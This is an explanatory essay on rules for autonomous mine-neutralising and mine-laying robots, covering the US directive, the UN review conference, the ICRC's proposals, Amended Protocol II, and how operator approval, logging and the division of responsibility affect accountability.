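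These rules date from January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. That deadline fell in early September, so the wording may have changed since.

The directive is also widely misunderstood. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander might exercise by setting the area and type of target in advance. A proposed bill would put some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. According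 to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve either.

International rules are at least two years away. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus and that the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough. A campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

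The 128 parties instead told the expert group to work out an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The delay leaves open whether states will use the draft's provision for excluding "certain types of systems", so a navy that wants its mine neutralisers excluded has two years to argue for this.

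### When the target is an object

Much of the objection to autonomous weapons concerns the targeting of people. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports a joint statement in which the heads of the UN and the ICRC described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line. An ICRC expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This objection does not apply to mines, which are not alive and cannot surrender or suffer. Destroying a mine also usually makes everybody nearby safer.

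The ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot predict. It would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of other autonomous weapons. A seabed neutraliser would meet several of these limits by design, because it searches a marked minefield only until its battery runs down, and a one-shot vehicle cannot attack twice.

Unpredictability could still be a problem. The GGE on LAWS draft says that a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly by learning during use. A detector that engineers retrain between missions, as in Project AMMO, would meet that requirement. But the draft also calls for a review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies its targets. If a new version reaches the vehicles every six days, lawyers can hardly repeat the whole review each time. They might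 instead approve the retraining process, a set of test targets, and a maximum error rate for each version.

Destroying a suspected mine endangers anyone close to the object or inside it. A diver may be inspecting it, or it may be a small crewed submarine resting on the bottom. On land, a farmer may have stopped beside a mine to wave a vehicle away. The laws of war require attackers to take precautions for civilians, but lawyers may disagree about whether destroying an enemy's mine is an "attack". Clearing leftover mines after the war almost certainly is not. A diver needs the same protection in either case, so a sensible navy would always require a check of the area.

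None of the three definitions of an autonomous weapon covers software that only dismisses contacts, because such software applies no force. A navy could therefore put a person in charge of every explosion and satisfy the strictest of the proposed rules, yet still let software dismiss contacts without human review, even though a missed mine could endanger later ships.

### Robots that lay mines

Unlike a neutraliser's charge, which explodes once at a known place, a mine may stay live for years, and the person who lays it does not know who will set it off. Its location largely determines who that could be. An anti-vehicle mine on a tank route mainly threatens soldiers while the fighting lasts, but one on a farm track may kill a tractor driver long afterwards. Software that chose where to lay mines would therefore help decide who might be harmed, without selecting a target in the directive's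 sense.

Drones commonly lay mines in Ukraine, and ground robots have laid some too. In December 2024, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, relayed a Ukrainian brigade's account of an attack near Lyptsi in which ground robots laid and cleared mines and no infantry took part. The account does not describe a robot choosing the locations by itself.

Amended Protocol II predates robots that lay mines. It treats a mine dropped from an aircraft as "remotely delivered", which should include one dropped from a drone. The user must record the mined area and, unless circumstances do not permit it, give effective advance warning if civilians may be affected. A ground robot that drives two kilometres and sets a mine down is harder to classify, because its operator is far away but the robot places the mine as directly as a soldier would. A cautious army would apply the stricter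 rules for remotely delivered mines to both drones and ground robots.

Robots could make it easier to keep the records that the protocol requires. A vehicle that stores the position of each mine to within a metre leaves a circle of about three square metres to search. If jamming increases the error to 20 metres, the circle grows to more than 1,250 square metres, and a deminer working at the Zimbabwean rate of 25 square metres a day would need 50 days to search it for one mine. An army that lays mines by robot under jamming therefore needs to record each position and how accurate it is.

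### What human approval achieves

The first argument for requiring a human decision before each explosion is that nobody can discipline a machine or ask it to explain itself in court. The GGE on LAWS draft states the principle that people and states stay accountable because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". A named person who must approve the charge also has a reason to take care, and can refuse. Investigators can later question that person about what they saw and why they went ahead.

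In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, argues that operators who had little control over a complex automated system can still take the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Iced-up speed sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Public attention went largely to their errors, although years of relying on automation had helped leave them unprepared.

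An operator who approves targets for a cableless neutraliser could end up in that position. Suppose the operator judges the usual nine mines and 50 rocks from single pictures. If the pictures are good and 95% of the answers are correct, the operator approves two or three rocks. If the water is cloudy and only 70% of the answers are correct, the operator approves 15 rocks and rejects nearly three mines. The same person makes six times as many errors because of the water conditions and a camera, lamp and modem that other people chose. If one of those 15 objects is a cable repeater, the log will list the operator as the person who approved it.

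Operators also tend to accept some of the software's mistakes. The rested sonar operators accepted about a quarter of its false cues. Someone who knows this and still gives an operator ten seconds per picture cannot fairly treat the operator's approval as an independent check.

Elish's criticism applies less to the operators of a SeaFox or a Defender-Viper, because they have live video and can usually wait, which gives them real control over the explosion. The risk of unfair blame grows as operators get fewer pictures, less time to decide and longer queues, and a navy can do something about each of these.

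One remedy is a fuller log, which should record the picture the operator saw, the software's score, how long the operator looked, how many other contacts were waiting, and when somebody last checked the area. A record of the button press alone only helps to identify whom to blame. A fuller log can also show that the interface hid a warning or that the commander allowed too little time. Designers have to choose what the vehicle saves before an accident happens, because nobody can recover a picture it did not save.

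Giving the operator time to refuse is just as important, and the charge should stay unfired if the operator does not answer. Refusing must also not harm the operator's career. A commander pushes crews to approve by measuring them on mines destroyed per day, or by asking for a written reason only when they refuse. The navy could add pictures of known harmless objects to the queue to check whether operators still reject them, since an operator who approves everything delays the work without exercising any judgement.

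A navy can also make each person responsible for the decisions they have the information to make. The operator who sees the picture can be responsible for judging whether the object is a mine, the officer with the radar, charts and divers' positions for judging whether the area is clear, and the commander for the detection threshold and the remaining risk. The certifying authority should state the error rate it accepted and the conditions under which that rate was measured. The Department of Defense already divides some duties this way. Military departments certify that operators have the right training, commanders must use a system as its designers and testers intended, and whoever authorises or operates it must take appropriate care.

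When people share the decision, each may assume that another has checked. If the radar officer thinks the operator is watching for divers, and the operator thinks the radar officer is, a diver is in more danger than if one person were in charge. A written list of who checks what would prevent this misunderstanding, but not the temptation to sign quickly. Whoever set the threshold and whoever accepted the search as complete are responsible for mines that the software leaves off its list.

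### The argument for full autonomy and the fear of precedent

Someone could reasonably oppose machines that kill soldiers but accept one that destroys mines on its own. Its mistakes mostly waste charges and time, and its success keeps a diver out of danger. A mine explodes without a person's judgement, so leaving it in place because no operator has approved its destruction does not keep force under human control, and the next ship may set it off. If the robot loses its link to the operator while a mine is drifting toward a crowded anchorage, requiring approval could get people killed.

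This argument is convincing when the type of mine is known, the area is closed and free of cables, wrecks and divers, and error rates have been measured. It weakens with each condition that is not met. Much of the Strait of Hormuz is crowded, and the threat there includes mines that may be new to American software. Removing the operator's approval would also save a navy little time in most minefields.

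Accepting an unaided neutraliser could also make it easier to accept other machines that choose their targets. Engineers could reuse much of the software that finds a mine, moves towards it and decides to explode. A review board that had approved one such vehicle would have a precedent for approving the next, which might target empty boats, and perhaps later one that targets boats with crews. Suppliers could advertise a safety record, even though an error rate measured on mines is a poor guide to errors with people. Limiting such machines to "objects" would do little to protect people, since tanks and ships are objects with people inside.

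There is little direct evidence that mine clearance has had this effect. Influence sweeps have set off mines for decades without a person approving each detonation, and the US directive already exempts some supervised defences against incoming attacks from senior review. These examples suggest either that armed forces can keep a permission narrow or that delegation began long before anyone proposed a neutraliser that works unaided.

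A government can write limits into its approval of an autonomous weapon. Under the 2023 directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its intended targets, surroundings or algorithms change substantially. An approval could therefore cover listed types of mine on the seabed within a marked area, and lapse if anyone used the vehicle against a boat. These limits would hold only if officials enforced them in wartime, when the deputy secretary could waive the new review.
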